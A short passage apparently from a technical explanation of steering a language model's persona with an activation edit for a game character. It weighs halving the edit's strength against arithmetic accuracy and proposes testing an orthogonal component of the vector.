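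Halving the edit's strength reduces the loss from 7 points to 2 and the trait score from 4.1 to 3.7 out of 5. This does little to identify the cause, because a weaker edit would reduce the loss whether it came from shared parts or out-of-range activations. If 3.7 is enough for the game, the developer can use the weaker edit, keep asking the model for full working and confirm the result on new problems. If the character needs the full-strength trait, the developer can then split the vector and test whether $v_{\perp}$ produces the trait without the arithmetic loss.
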